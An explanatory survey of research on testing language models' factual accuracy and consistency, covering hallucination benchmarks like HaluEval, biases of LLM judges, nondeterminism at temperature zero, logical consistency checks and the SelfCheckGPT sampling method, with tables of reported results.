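| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarization | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 79.4% |
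| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 49.6% | 44.0% | 49.6% | 20.5% |
| Always "no" | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 80.5% |

Always answering "no" would have scored higher than ChatGPT's 79.4% on general requests, apparently its best result. The paper also reports 86.2% for the same test without explaining the difference.

In question answering, ChatGPT judged 10,000 answers, roughly half of them false, and made about 3,740 errors. In 3,109 of these it accepted a false answer, so it missed about three in five of the false answers. It was even more lenient with summaries, as Luo and colleagues had found, but in dialogue most of its errors were correct responses that it marked as false.

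Giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its accuracy in question answering from 62.6% to 76.8%. Showing it the right and wrong answers together lowered its accuracy to 49.2%, whereas showing it pairs of summaries had raised its accuracy in Luo and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that ChatGPT itself had picked the wrong answers that seemed most convincing during the filtering step.

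HaluEval remained in use, for example in the safety test suite *aiXamine* (2025). But *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval and other data tend to be longer than correct ones. A detector could therefore score well by measuring length instead of checking facts.

### Poor writers can be good checkers

*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) tested separately how often language models hallucinate and how well they detect hallucinations. Four models first wrote short paragraphs about subjects from Wikipedia, and workers checked every sentence against the encyclopedia. A paragraph failed if it contained even one unsupported sentence. Only 22.7% of the paragraphs by the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, passed, and none by the worst, Google's FLAN-T5, did. The samples were small, with 22 paragraphs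 from GPT-3.5 and 25 from FLAN-T5.

The researchers then gave models a statement and ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and asked whether the statement was factual. FLAN-T5, which had done worst at writing, was about as accurate as ChatGPT on three sets of statements: 93.8% against 92.8%, 85.5% against 87.3%, and 82.0% against 79.1%. In the model-written paragraphs, 76% of the sentences FLAN-T5 accepted were factual, compared with 52% for ChatGPT, which again accepted too many. But FLAN-T5 also rejected more of the true sentences.

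The apparent contradiction largely disappears once we consider what the checker needs to do. Writing a paragraph from memory requires knowledge, whereas checking a statement against a passage is mostly reading. The results with different evidence support this explanation:

| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| The correct passage | 93.3% | 94.4% |
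| Ten random passages | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| A false sentence contradicting the right verdict | 9.4% | 24.0% |

ChatGPT was clearly better than the other model when neither was given evidence, presumably because it had more factual knowledge. Both models usually gave the wrong verdict when given a false sentence as evidence. A model used as a judge is therefore only as reliable as the text it checks against, which is a particular concern when that text comes from the open web.

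### Order, length and self-preference

Many testers used language models to judge which of two answers was better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found that the verdict could depend on which answer came first. They compared 80 answers from ChatGPT with 80 from Vicuna-13B, an openly available chatbot. Swapping the order changed 66 of the 80 verdicts when ChatGPT was the judge and 37 when GPT-4 was, even though the instructions said not to let the order affect the judgement. When one chatbot was clearly better, GPT-4 changed only four of 80 verdicts, so order matters most in close comparisons.

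In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of order and length. To test length, they took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer but no more informative.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |
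| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |

The evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to draw a conclusion.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But they were judging which answer was better overall, and people can prefer a false answer. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case, the answers it was grading misled it on a problem it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to reason step by step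 cut the failures to six, and giving it a reference answer cut them to three.

The usual remedy for order effects is to run the judge twice with the answers swapped and average the scores, or declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. Wang and colleagues also asked the judge to give reasons before scores, and averaged several attempts. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human graders rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, still below the human graders' average of 71.7%. For the other biases, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adjusting scores for length and choosing a judge from a different model family than the one under test. It also lists a bias towards confident prose, which Hosking and colleagues had also found in people.

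These biases persist in newer models, though unevenly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be due to chance. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may fail for another. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in judges that handle images as well as text.

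### How far recent judges can be trusted on facts

Language models grade most reliably when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference, as in SimpleQA. Results for harder grading tasks vary widely. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests knowledge of little-known subjects, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same grades as human annotators for 90% to 93% of the answers, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. It scored all four models slightly too high, by 2.0 percentage points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 points for the others. This difference is consistent with self-preference but too small to establish it.

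The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) erred in the other direction, by grading too strictly. It agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions (a kappa of about 0.74). In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, sometimes because the answer was correct but not specific enough. The judge's grades would put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% under the human grades.

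In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. Its weighted kappa with human graders was 0.40 on whether answers stuck to the retrieved text, but only 0.14 on whether they were correct, where it was too lenient. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a language model's ratings of legal judgments also correlated less with experts' ratings on factual consistency (0.45) than on three other qualities (0.63 to 0.77), including logical reasoning. A recent model can therefore still grade unreliably, so testers need to check a sample of its grades by hand for each new task.

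The result of that check can depend on who the human raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise does not explain the gap, and a judge 64 times larger did not close it.

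## Asking the same question again and in different words

Graders need a reference answer, a source or their own knowledge to decide whether a chatbot is right, but they can check its consistency using only its answers. If two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, although graders can't tell which from the conflict alone.

### Identical repeats

The simplest check is to send exactly the same prompt several times. When the answer is a single letter, checking whether two answers match is trivial, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out. The tester can then report the share of pairs of answers that match. Five runs make ten pairs, so if four answers are "yes" and one is "no", six pairs match and agreement is 60%.

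Like raw agreement between two doctors, this figure is high whenever most answers are alike. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, but works for any number of runs:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a chatbot labels 100 texts as news or not news, and six of the labels change when it repeats the task. If half the labels are "news", chance alone would produce about 50% disagreement, and alpha is 0.88. If only a tenth are "news", chance would produce about 18%, and alpha is 0.67.

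In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) tested how consistently gpt-3.5-turbo labeled texts when instructions were repeated or reworded. Social scientists had begun using ChatGPT instead of human assistants to label texts, a task for which they usually expect an alpha, a measure of agreement, of at least 0.8. In April 2023, Reiss took 234 texts from German-language websites and wrote ten instructions that all asked whether a text was news. He submitted each text with each instruction ten times at a temperature of 0.25 and ten times at 1, for a total of 46,800 requests costing $152.

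At the lower temperature, answers to identical requests agreed well, with an alpha above 0.9. At temperature 1, the default, alpha was below 0.8 for single answers. Taking the majority of five answers raised it to 0.85.

Changing the instruction reduced agreement far more. Two of the instructions differed only in using "rate" and "rating" instead of "classify" and "classification", yet alpha between them never exceeded 0.6, even when Reiss compared majorities of ten answers. A majority vote removes most of the randomness, so the wording itself must have changed the answers. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha for single answers averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70. The texts were cluttered with menus and other irrelevant website content, and Reiss expected better agreement on cleaner or English texts.

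Reiss recommended repeating every request at least three times and using the majority label. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) tried this on propaganda techniques in news articles and found that it did not improve the results. The two findings are compatible because Reiss measured only whether the labels were stable. Taking a majority of three raises accuracy from 70% to 78% for a text the model usually labels correctly, but lowers it from 30% to 22% for one it usually labels incorrectly, making the wrong label more consistent. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) later turned both of Reiss's comparisons, repeats and rewordings, into a standard score with free software to calculate it.

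Repeated answers are harder to compare when they are computer programs, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *LLM is Like a Box of Chocolates*, Ouyang, Harman and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the programs' outputs. They asked ChatGPT five times to solve each of 829 coding problems from three benchmarks, then ran the five programs on the benchmarks' own tests. For 73% of the problems in CodeContests, 60% in APPS and 66% in HumanEval, they found "not a single equal test output" among the five.

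The figures must mean that the five programs never all gave the same output, which can happen when four are correct and the fifth crashes. If no two programs had ever agreed on a test, at most one of the five could have passed it, so ChatGPT would have passed at most 20% of the tests for those problems. Its average on HumanEval could then not have exceeded 47%, but it was 55%. On 48% of the HumanEval problems, one attempt passed every test and another passed none, which is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

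GPT-4 was about as unstable as GPT-3.5. On 54% of the HumanEval problems, its best attempt passed every test and its worst passed none, although it passed more tests on average (73%) than GPT-3.5. Ouyang and colleagues call it slightly worse than GPT-3.5 overall, partly because the average gap between its best and worst attempts was 0.60, against 0.36 for GPT-3.5. The 0.36 must be a mistake, because GPT-3.5 had a gap of 1 on 48% of the problems, so its average gap must be at least 0.48.

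### Temperature zero

Ouyang and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero made the answers much more consistent but did not remove all the variation, as many researchers who used that setting had assumed. On CodeContests, the share of problems on which the five programs never all produced the same output fell from 73% to 16%. At a temperature of 2, the programs passed only 1% of the tests, and their pass rates varied less from one attempt to the next than at the default setting because nearly every attempt failed.

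In theory, a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. In practice, providers process requests in batches, and the batch can slightly change the calculated probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that change can decide which one the model picks, which then affects the rest of the answer. *GYROval* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large model with publicly available internals and got 80 different texts. With software that made the calculation independent of the batch, it got the same text all 1,000 times.

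A chatbot can change its wording without changing its answer. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's runs at temperature zero produced distinct texts, but these shared most of their words. Rewording the input raised the share of distinct texts to 57%. Answers are least stable where the model gives more than one option a substantial probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that hardware-related variation mattered for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

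Temperature zero can also distort an accuracy score. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every yes/no question, a user at temperature 1 gets 60% of the answers right, but a tester at temperature zero records 100%. *GYROval* cites a similar warning that lowering the temperature may reduce random variation only by introducing bias.

Some newer models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same task three times, using the prompt that had worked best. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid results varied for ten of the 43 items tested. *M-GATE* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can vary by a few percentage points between runs, most of all for models that reason at length before answering, because an early difference has more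 text in which to grow.

### Four rules for related questions

Repeating a prompt reveals only random variation. To find contradictions that persist without randomness, testers have to change the question in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this, built from existing language tasks. *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) applied much of it to ChatGPT. The paper's first version appeared on 11 March 2023, three days before the release of GPT-4, and the final version, in November, also covered GPT-4.

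They used four tasks. In MRPC, the model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. RTE and SNLI ask whether one text entails another, meaning that the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. WiC asks whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. If f stands for the model's answer, the four rules are:

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | f(x) = f(x′), if x and x′ mean the same | Rewording a text should not change the answer |
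| Negation | f(x) ≠ f(x*), if x* means the opposite of x | Reversing the meaning should change the answer |
| Order | f(x, y) = f(y, x) | Swapping the two texts should not change the answer |
| Transitivity | If X → Y and Y → Z, then X → Z | Two answers can settle a third |

ChatGPT broke the transitivity rule when asked whether pairs of sentences used the word "carry" in the same sense. It answered that "The airwaves carry the sound" and "Sound carries well over water" use the word in the same sense, and that "You must carry your camping gear" uses it in a different sense from "Sound carries well over water". The airwaves sentence and the camping gear sentence must therefore use it in different senses, but ChatGPT answered that they use it in the same sense.

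Not every rule holds for every question. Negating a sentence about football doesn't stop it from being about sport. Entailment also normally works in only one direction: "A dog is barking in the park" entails "A dog is barking", but not the other way round. Jang and colleagues therefore used the order rule in RTE only where the right answer was "not entailment". They argued that the first text in RTE is always more specific, so if it doesn't entail the second, the second can't entail it either.

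The inconsistency rate is the share of tested cases that break the rule. In one MRPC pair that ChatGPT failed, the first sentence said officers had brought a man the six pepperoni pizzas and two six-packs of soft drinks he wanted, and the second mentioned six pizzas and soda that police had delivered. ChatGPT answered that the sentences meant the same thing because the second was a simplified version of the first. When the sentences were swapped, it answered that they did not, because the type of pizza and the drinks were different. Either answer is defensible, but the order of two sentences can't change whether they mean the same thing, so the pair counts as inconsistent whatever the reference answer is.

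The conditioned rate leaves out cases in which the model got the original question wrong. The pizza pair would count towards it only if ChatGPT's first answer, "yes", was correct. This restriction matters most for entailment. If a model wrongly says that one text entails another and then denies the reverse, it has made a mistake but hasn't contradicted itself.

Consistency also has to be measured separately from accuracy, as an example in BECEL shows. A model answers ten questions and gets the last two wrong. It then answers the same ten with the inputs swapped and gets the first two wrong. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but four of its ten answers have changed.

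### How ChatGPT and GPT-4 did

Jang and Lukasiewicz found that ChatGPT changed its answer on 9.4% to 20.0% of the benchmark's paraphrases, depending on the task. When ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases itself, it still changed more than 10% of its answers.

Some of these changes in answer may be reasonable, because the paraphrases could differ slightly in meaning. Jang and colleagues produced the paraphrases with Quillbot, an online rewriting tool, and kept those that three people gave an average similarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. In one example, a text mentions a boy pushing a shopping cart. ChatGPT accepted the statement that "a boy" was pushing a cart, but with "a young man" instead, it answered that the text didn't establish whether this was true. The order rule avoids this problem because the words stay the same.

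These are some of the inconsistency rates for order and transitivity. Jang and Lukasiewicz took prompt set A from the research group EleutherAI and prompt set B from a 2022 paper. Electra-large and T5-large are older models that had extra training on each task.

| Model | Order, MRPC | Order, RTE | Order, RTE, conditioned | Order, WiC | Transitivity, WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompts A | 13.0% | 45.0% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
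| ChatGPT, prompts B | 14.5% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 23.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4, prompts A | 11.0% | 54.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4, prompts B | 9.0% | 17.0% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Electra-large | 5.3% | 6.7% | – | 7.9% | 46.5% |
| T5-large | 4.2% | 8.0% | – | 6.3% | 45.3% |

The most striking figure is the 45% of answers that ChatGPT changed on RTE. Jang and Lukasiewicz cut the larger test sets to 200 items to save on requests, so this figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. It also overstates how often ChatGPT contradicted itself. Of the 90 changed answers, at most 39 can belong to questions ChatGPT had first answered correctly, given the conditioned rate of 19.7%. In the others, it had wrongly claimed an entailment, which it could then deny when the order was reversed without contradicting itself. A conditioned rate of 20% to 33% is still poor for a change that should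 have had no effect.

ChatGPT did better than the older models on negation, where they had been weakest. In BECEL, Electra-large gave the same answer to 77% of the MRPC pairs even after the meaning of one sentence was reversed. ChatGPT's advantage on transitivity came almost entirely from WiC. On SNLI, its inconsistency rate was 2.1% or 2.6%, depending on the prompts, compared with 2.5% and 2.9% for the older models.

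### Whether larger models solve the problem

Jang and Lukasiewicz considered three possible remedies and were sceptical of all of them. The first was better prompts. ChatGPT's results with the two sets of prompts did not differ significantly on any test, and GPT-4's differed only on the order test for RTE, where the gap was large (54.5% against 17.0%). They also argue that two prompts describing the same task mean the same thing, so if one makes the model more consistent, the model has broken the paraphrase rule in another way. This is a fair criticism of the model, but a user who finds a better prompt still gets more consistent answers.

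Adding two worked examples to the prompt made ChatGPT less consistent. The rate at which its answers changed with the order of the inputs rose from 20.0% to 39.5% on WiC and from 45.0% to 55.0% on RTE. In several cases, it also changed its answer when the two examples were swapped.

Jang and Lukasiewicz's boldest claim is that larger models and more training data are unlikely to solve the problem. GPT-4 was significantly more consistent than ChatGPT on some tests, including order and transitivity in WiC with both sets of prompts. They saw no discernible improvement in the other 77% of comparisons. But with 200 items per test, two rates of around 13% have to differ by nearly 7 points before the difference is significant. GPT-4's order rate on SNLI with prompts B was 2.5%, compared with 6.5% for ChatGPT, and the test was too small to distinguish that improvement from chance. Failing to detect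 an improvement in most comparisons is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Comparing two models is also weak evidence about the effect of size in general, particularly as OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how its training differed. BECEL allows a better comparison because it includes small and large versions of the same models. Jang and colleagues concluded that large versions do not necessarily do better. This is true but a limited claim, since the larger GPT-2 was more consistent than the smaller one on 14 of the 19 tests. Jang and Lukasiewicz also object that training ever larger models takes too much money and energy, which is a reason not to rely on size but not evidence that size fails to help.

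### Answers that nobody can check yet

All the tasks in BECEL have reference answers, so a tester could have measured accuracy instead. Consistency checks are more valuable when no reference answer exists. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (June 2023) to predictions such as whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. Nobody can grade such a forecast yet, but a tester can check whether the probabilities a model gives for the event and its opposite add up to one.

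Their general rule has the form:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the questions, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold for the answers

For the Senate, P is the relation "x₂ is the negation of x₁", and Q is "the two probabilities sum to one". A single exception proves that the model is wrong somewhere. Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 sets of questions for four such rules and scored each violation from 0 to 1:

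| Rule | Sets of questions | Size of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | Distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 |
| Paraphrase | 104 | Largest gap between forecasts for the same event |
| Monotonicity | 50 | (1 − ρ) / 2 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | Square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) |

Monotonicity applies to quantities that can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, so a model's forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 shouldn't fall from one date to the next. The rank correlation between the forecasts and the years, ρ, is 1 if the forecasts always rise and −1 if they always fall. The signs are reversed for records that can only fall, such as the fastest time for the 100 metres.

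Bayes' rule links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each if the other happens. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 50% and event B 40%, and puts A at 60% if B happens. The probability of both is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the probability of B if A happens must be 0.24/0.5, or 48%. If the model answers 30% instead, the probability of both comes out as 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The violation is the square root of the difference between 0.24 and 0.15, which is 0.3.

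Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it was greater than 0.2. They asked each question several times at temperature zero and used the median:

| Rule | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was clearly more consistent on three of the four rules, which counts against Jang and Lukasiewicz's pessimism. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks such as Bayes' rule might keep exposing errors as models improve. But the scoring explains part of the Bayes' rule result. Because of the square root, a gap of only 0.04 between the two products counts as a strong violation, whereas the negation test allows a gap of 0.2. Products of probabilities are smaller than the probabilities themselves, so some adjustment makes sense,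 but the rates for different rules aren't directly comparable.

Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with four identical copies of each question instead of four wordings, to find out how much of the inconsistency was random. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. Any test with reworded questions needs this control, because a model that changes 10% of its answers when the question is repeated word for word will also appear to react to paraphrases.

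The researchers then tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to state the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise amounts to five of the 104 questions, so it may be due to chance. Either way, there was no sign that training a model to pass one check would make it more consistent in general.

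The same approach works for decisions people disagree about. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. Even Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, sometimes evaluated a position very differently after a rotation of the board that made no difference to the game. Such failures were rare, and the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 positions.

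A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and Bayes exactly, even though its answers are uninformative. Fluri and colleagues therefore treat a violation as proof of an error, but do not treat passing the checks as a reason to trust the forecaster.

### Reformulated questions in 2026

Researchers have since used these methods on newer models. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) reused BECEL with a setup based on Jang and Lukasiewicz's. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, July 2026) introduced a benchmark that changes one logical feature of a question at a time to find out which changes cause inconsistent answers.

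The dataset contains 350 families of five questions, each with a basic version and four reformulations. In one family, the basic version states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the first statement with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Another version uses a double negation, asking whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the correct answer, and the last uses the passive voice. The model has to reply "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

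Gu and Chen tested the models in April 2026. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini answer immediately by default but can also reason first. In the table, a family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right. The last three columns give the share of families in which the model correctly answered both the basic question and that column's reformulation.

| Model | Basic question right | Consistent families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
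|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

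Gu and Chen's "family consistency" is partly a measure of accuracy, because a model that got all five versions wrong in a compatible way would be consistent but would fail the test. This hardly affects the result for GPT-5.4-mini. It got 98.9% of the basic questions right but only 60.3% of the families, so in at least 38.6% of the families it answered the basic question correctly and then contradicted itself. If it had made independent errors on 1.1% of all questions, it would have got about 95% of the families right, so the need for five right answers does not explain the gap.

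Larger models again did not always do better. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-5.4-mini, but o4-mini, a small model that always reasons before it answers, beat both. Telling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step made no significant difference.

The contradictions came mainly from logical operations and seldom from changes of style. GPT-5.4 got only half of the families with stacked negations right. One example asks whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, which few people would ask a chatbot. When questions were in the passive voice, every model scored at least 94%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, when ChatGPT changed its answer on 9% to 20% of paraphrases, because Gu and Chen's questions are short puzzles made from templates, and most of them supply every fact the model needs.

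Reasoning did not raise GPT-5.4's overall score, because a large drop in one category cancelled out large gains in others. Its score on stacked negations rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", its score fell from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions and was wrong each time. When Gu and Chen leave that category out, reasoning raises GPT-5.4's share of consistent families from 85.7% to 97.7%.

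## Sampling many answers to spot invented facts

Contradictions between a chatbot's answers can also help a user judge a single answer. Suppose a chatbot writes a biography, and the user requests the same biography twenty more times. If the model learned the person's birthplace in training, the same town should appear in most versions, but if it made the town up, the town will probably vary. This lets the user look for invented facts without a reference answer, a search engine or the model's word probabilities.

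*SelfCheckGPT*, published in March 2023 by Manakul, Liusie and Gales at the University of Cambridge, turned this idea into a score for each sentence. In the paper's example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" gives "footballer" a high probability because Messi probably appears many times in its training data. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many occupations, so its answer will vary from one attempt to the next.

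### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

The method has four steps:

1. The model writes the main answer at temperature zero.
2. It answers the same request 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples. The sentence's score runs from 0 (probably true) to 1 (probably invented).
4. The average over all sentences is the score of the whole passage.

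The third step is the difficult one, because a sample may state the same fact in other words. The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison. In the prompt variant, a language model reads one sample and has to answer yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here x₁ is the value for the first sample and N is the number of samples. If the replies for four samples are yes, no, no and something unclear, the score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

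The entailment variant uses a much smaller model, trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It gives each option a raw score, and the program turns two of them into a probability:

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Here, z_c is the raw contradiction score and z_e is the raw entailment score. The sentence's score is the average of P(contradiction) over all samples.

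The two variants differ when a sample doesn't mention the fact. Suppose a sentence describes someone's schooling, but a sample leaves it out, and the small model assigns 90% to "neither", 6% to contradiction and 4% to entailment. The formula excludes the 90% and gives 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, which is nearly undecided. In the prompt variant, the right reply is "no", which counts as 1, so a true detail that few samples include can look invented.

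The other three variants use older techniques:

- The similarity variant finds the sentence in each sample that most resembles the one under test and measures how close they are.
- The question variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the main answer and from each sample, and counts the mismatches.
- The word-count variant, the cheapest, counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in all the answers together. In its best version, the rarest word decides the score, so a year that appears in only one of 21 texts is suspicious.

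A later detector, *SelfCheck-Eval*, refines the word count by grouping words with very similar meanings, so a rare word is less suspicious if a synonym appears often in the samples.

### The test on GPT-3's biographies

The researchers had to create their own test data, so they asked GPT-3 for Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. They avoided very obscure subjects by choosing from the longest fifth of the articles in an existing collection. ChatGPT wrote none of the passages and served only as the checker in the prompt variant, so the results do not directly show how well the method detects facts that ChatGPT itself invents.

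Human readers labelled all 1,908 sentences. They found 39.9% wholly false, 33.1% partly false and 27.0% accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement on whether a sentence contained an error had a kappa of 0.75.

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A program ranks the sentences from most to least suspicious, then flags the first one, the first two and so on. At each point, precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, and recall is the share of all sentences with errors that the program has flagged so far. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores 72.96 out of 100, because about 73% of the sentences contain errors.

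The same calculation can measure how well a method finds accurate sentences, where random guessing scores 27.04. The last column below shows how closely the passage scores correlated with the human labels.

| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's own probabilities, least likely word | 87.51 | 50.46 | 0.58 |
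| SelfCheckGPT, similarity | 81.96 | 44.23 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, questions | 84.26 | 48.14 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word count | 85.63 | 58.47 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.50 | 66.08 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 0.78 |

The prompt variant scored about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect, while the best score based on GPT-3's word probabilities was about halfway. The prompt variant's result was strong for a method that uses only text. The entailment variant did almost as well and needs less computation.

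The method was worse at identifying sentences that readers could trust. A score of 67.09 means that, averaged over all levels of recall, about a third of the sentences it ranked as safest contained an error. It also did less well on a harder test, which was to find only the wholly false sentences after the 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented completely were removed. The prompt variant scored 53.19 on this test, compared with at most 38.89 for GPT-3's probabilities and 29.72 for chance.

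### Other models' probabilities, reference texts and fewer samples

A tester who can't see a chatbot's word probabilities could feed its text to an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *SelfCheckGPT* tested this too, with poor results. The best substitute, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, scored 80.92 at most, and its passage scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the human labels on the same measure. Some other models did worse than chance when the researchers used the probabilities those models gave to GPT-3's words. Models differ in their phrasing, so another model may give a low probability to an ordinary word in GPT-3's prose even when the fact is correct.

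The prompt variant worked better with a real reference text than with samples. When it compared each sentence with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, its main score barely changed (93.59), but its score for finding accurate sentences rose from 67.09 to 73.11. Its score in the harder test rose from 53.19 to 65.26, and its correlation for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Sampling is therefore most useful when no good source is available. The word-count variant did much worse with the Wikipedia paragraph, which was too short to give useful counts.

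Most users needed fewer than 20 samples, since using four lowered the prompt variant's correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. Checking all the sentences against 20 samples took 38,160 yes-or-no questions and cost about $20 with ChatGPT or $200 with GPT-3. GPT-3 could also check its own text, reaching a correlation of 0.73 with four samples.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, had proposed another way to measure variation a month earlier. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty: it is zero if a model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. Applied to exact wordings, it is misleading because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues therefore grouped answers by meaning before calculating it:

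semantic entropy = − sum over all groups of P(group) × ln P(group)

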